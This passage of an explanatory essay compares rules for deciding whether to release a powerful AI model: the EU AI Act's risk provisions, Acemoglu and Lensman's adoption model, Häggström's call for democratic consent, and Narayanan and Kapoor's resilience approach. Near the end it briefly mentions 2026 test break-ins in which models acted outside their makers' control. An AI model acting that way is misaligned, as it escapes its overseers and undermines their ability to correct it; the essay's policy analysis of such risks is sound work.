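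Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe a dispute about this rule. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, this means no precaution is too expensive, so a provider can't tell when it has done enough.

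Something similar had already happened with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a safety standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and the standards body later clarified that in Europe they could not. The organizations that certify devices reported that it was now unclear where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers still weighed costs against safety, but the strict wording encouraged them to hide it.

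The European Parliament's 2023 amendments introduced reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer this approach because providers would have to justify openly where they stopped reducing risk. They recognize that such judgements depend on values, and want regulators and affected people to help make them. Under the drafts, most providers would have certified their own systems against technical standards. This would have given the engineers on standards committees a large say in how much risk the public bears.

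However, a provider can take every reasonable precaution, as the rule requires, and still be left with a risk that is too high. The drafts therefore also required the remaining risk to be acceptable, so providers would have needed a threshold for that.

### What EU law now requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. A measure can be technically feasible but unreasonably expensive, so the final wording does not fully settle the dispute over whether cost should limit risk reduction.

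The model in our example would come under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models. All providers must publish a summary of the training data and, unless they qualify for an open-source exemption, document how they built the model. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

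The Act does not require a provider to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. It requires them to assess and reduce risks, but doesn't set a level of risk at which they must stop. Benefits can still matter when the Commission decides what to do about a model, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. But the Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model without judging whether AI, or even that model, is a net harm.

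### Keeping options open

If some harms are irreversible, waiting is valuable because it lets people learn more before they commit. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call the discovery of such uses a "disaster", after which some industries that already use the technology can't switch back and continue to suffer the damage.

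Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. Let *μ*₀ be the initial probability that it will, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to

*μ* = *μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ*₀ + *μ*₀e^(−*λt*)).

An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds

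*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*.

Here *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and *K* is everything it would lose from then on by being stuck.

In their worked example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

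| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still to come | Industries that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | The same share at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so being stuck with it is worse. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. This result holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

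In the model, companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform, for example, may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A tax on each use could correct this, as could a rule that lets low-risk industries adopt freely but makes the most dangerous ones wait.

In our example, this reasoning favours starting with a few vetted customers and uses that people can easily give up. It also counts heavily against publishing the weights. *Radical Optionality* makes the related argument that governments should respond to uncertainty about powerful AI by keeping their options open and building the capacity to oversee it.

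Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are highly uncertain, so the figure of 40 to 60 years isn't a forecast or a recommendation for AI. For instance, they assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, they would learn little during a long wait.

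The model is also a poor guide to extinction risk. In the model, damage occurs only in industries that have adopted the technology, so slow adoption limits the loss, but a single release might be enough to kill everyone. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, where patients die waiting.

### Asking the people exposed

All three rules so far could let a company or a regulator decide alone, and Häggström objects to that. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believed GPT-5 might endanger.

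OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and no such catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show that the decision was right. Häggström compares the release to the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but in their report they called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge still went ahead with the test without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

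In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could veto a technology, nobody could introduce one that affects everybody. Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent instead of individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

For the company in our example, this means waiting for a public mandate. Voting on every model would be impractical, so voters would more plausibly approve a general policy, such as a limit on risk and an agency to enforce it. But an American election would leave out most of the people at risk, and no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote.

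Consent also has to be informed. That is difficult when experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand and when, as the Harvard survey suggested, a newcomer's estimate may depend on which speaker they heard last.

Another objection is that delay also needs consent. A person with a fatal disease might never have agreed to wait for a medicine that AI could help find. Häggström could answer that failing to rescue someone is not as bad as endangering them, and many people would agree. But that is a moral claim, and anyone who requires consent for a release but not for a delay already relies on it.

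### The value judgements that remain

| Rule | What the company should do | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Depends on the limit and the burden of proof | Which harms count, and how much risk is too much |
| Reasonable reduction | Install the filter before any release | What lives, privacy and lost uses are worth |
| Open options | Start with vetted customers and keep the weights private | Which losses are irreversible, and whose matter |
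| Consent | Wait for a public mandate | Who gets a vote, and how large a majority is enough |

Part of the definition-first claim therefore still applies to each rule, since nobody can apply them using facts alone. But the value judgements they require are much narrower than a definition of good and bad outcomes. To limit the risk of extinction, a regulator has to decide that extinction is bad and how much risk of it to allow, but doesn't have to decide whether wealth matters more than self-government.

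People who prefer different rules may also agree about a particular option. For example, publishing a model's weights immediately does badly under all four rules because it makes misuse harder to prevent, lets anyone who downloads the model remove its safeguards, can't be undone, and exposes everyone to the risk without asking them.

### Building resilience without probabilities

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless argue for publishing model weights. This is part of their case for making policy without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Like other sceptics about p(doom), they think such estimates have no sound basis. They also think nobody can reliably estimate what a restriction would achieve, since it might make things worse. Finally, they argue that a government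 should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. One aim is to reduce the uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment is real. They want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, monitor its uses and failures, and consider whether each policy decision would produce better evidence. The comparison is optimistic, though, because an asteroid's path follows known laws and a powerful AI's behaviour does not.

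Their other aim is *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't easily tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put most of the effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for more diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

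The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, develops the argument for resilience. It estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to the best models gains little time. Resilience would still help after the restrictions had failed. But the paper predicts a rough transition, in which schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. It also acknowledges that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. If a government chooses resilience over restrictions and then fails to build it, it will have neither.

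The most serious objection is that a society can recover from a harm only if enough of it survives. People can patch their computers after an attack to prepare for the next one, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience includes preparations that stop a shock from becoming a disaster. They also expect organizations to give AI important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work, so a dangerous system would usually fail early and its makers would redesign it. The break-ins during tests in 2026 weaken that reply, because those models acted outside their makers' control before anyone had trusted them with important work.

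Several defences are better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail together. If three independent defences each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets past them all. If an AI that can defeat one defence can usually defeat the others, close to one in ten could get through. Even that rate may be tolerable if people can repair the harm.

Resilience also requires value judgements, since people have to choose what to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes democracy, a free press and fair labour markets. They believe that most of their proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. But they concede that open models and greater competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing both cautiously while being ready to change course. A government that later changes its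 policy on open models can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. To decide whether to allow the release of an open model, it has to judge how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, even if it never puts a number on that likelihood.
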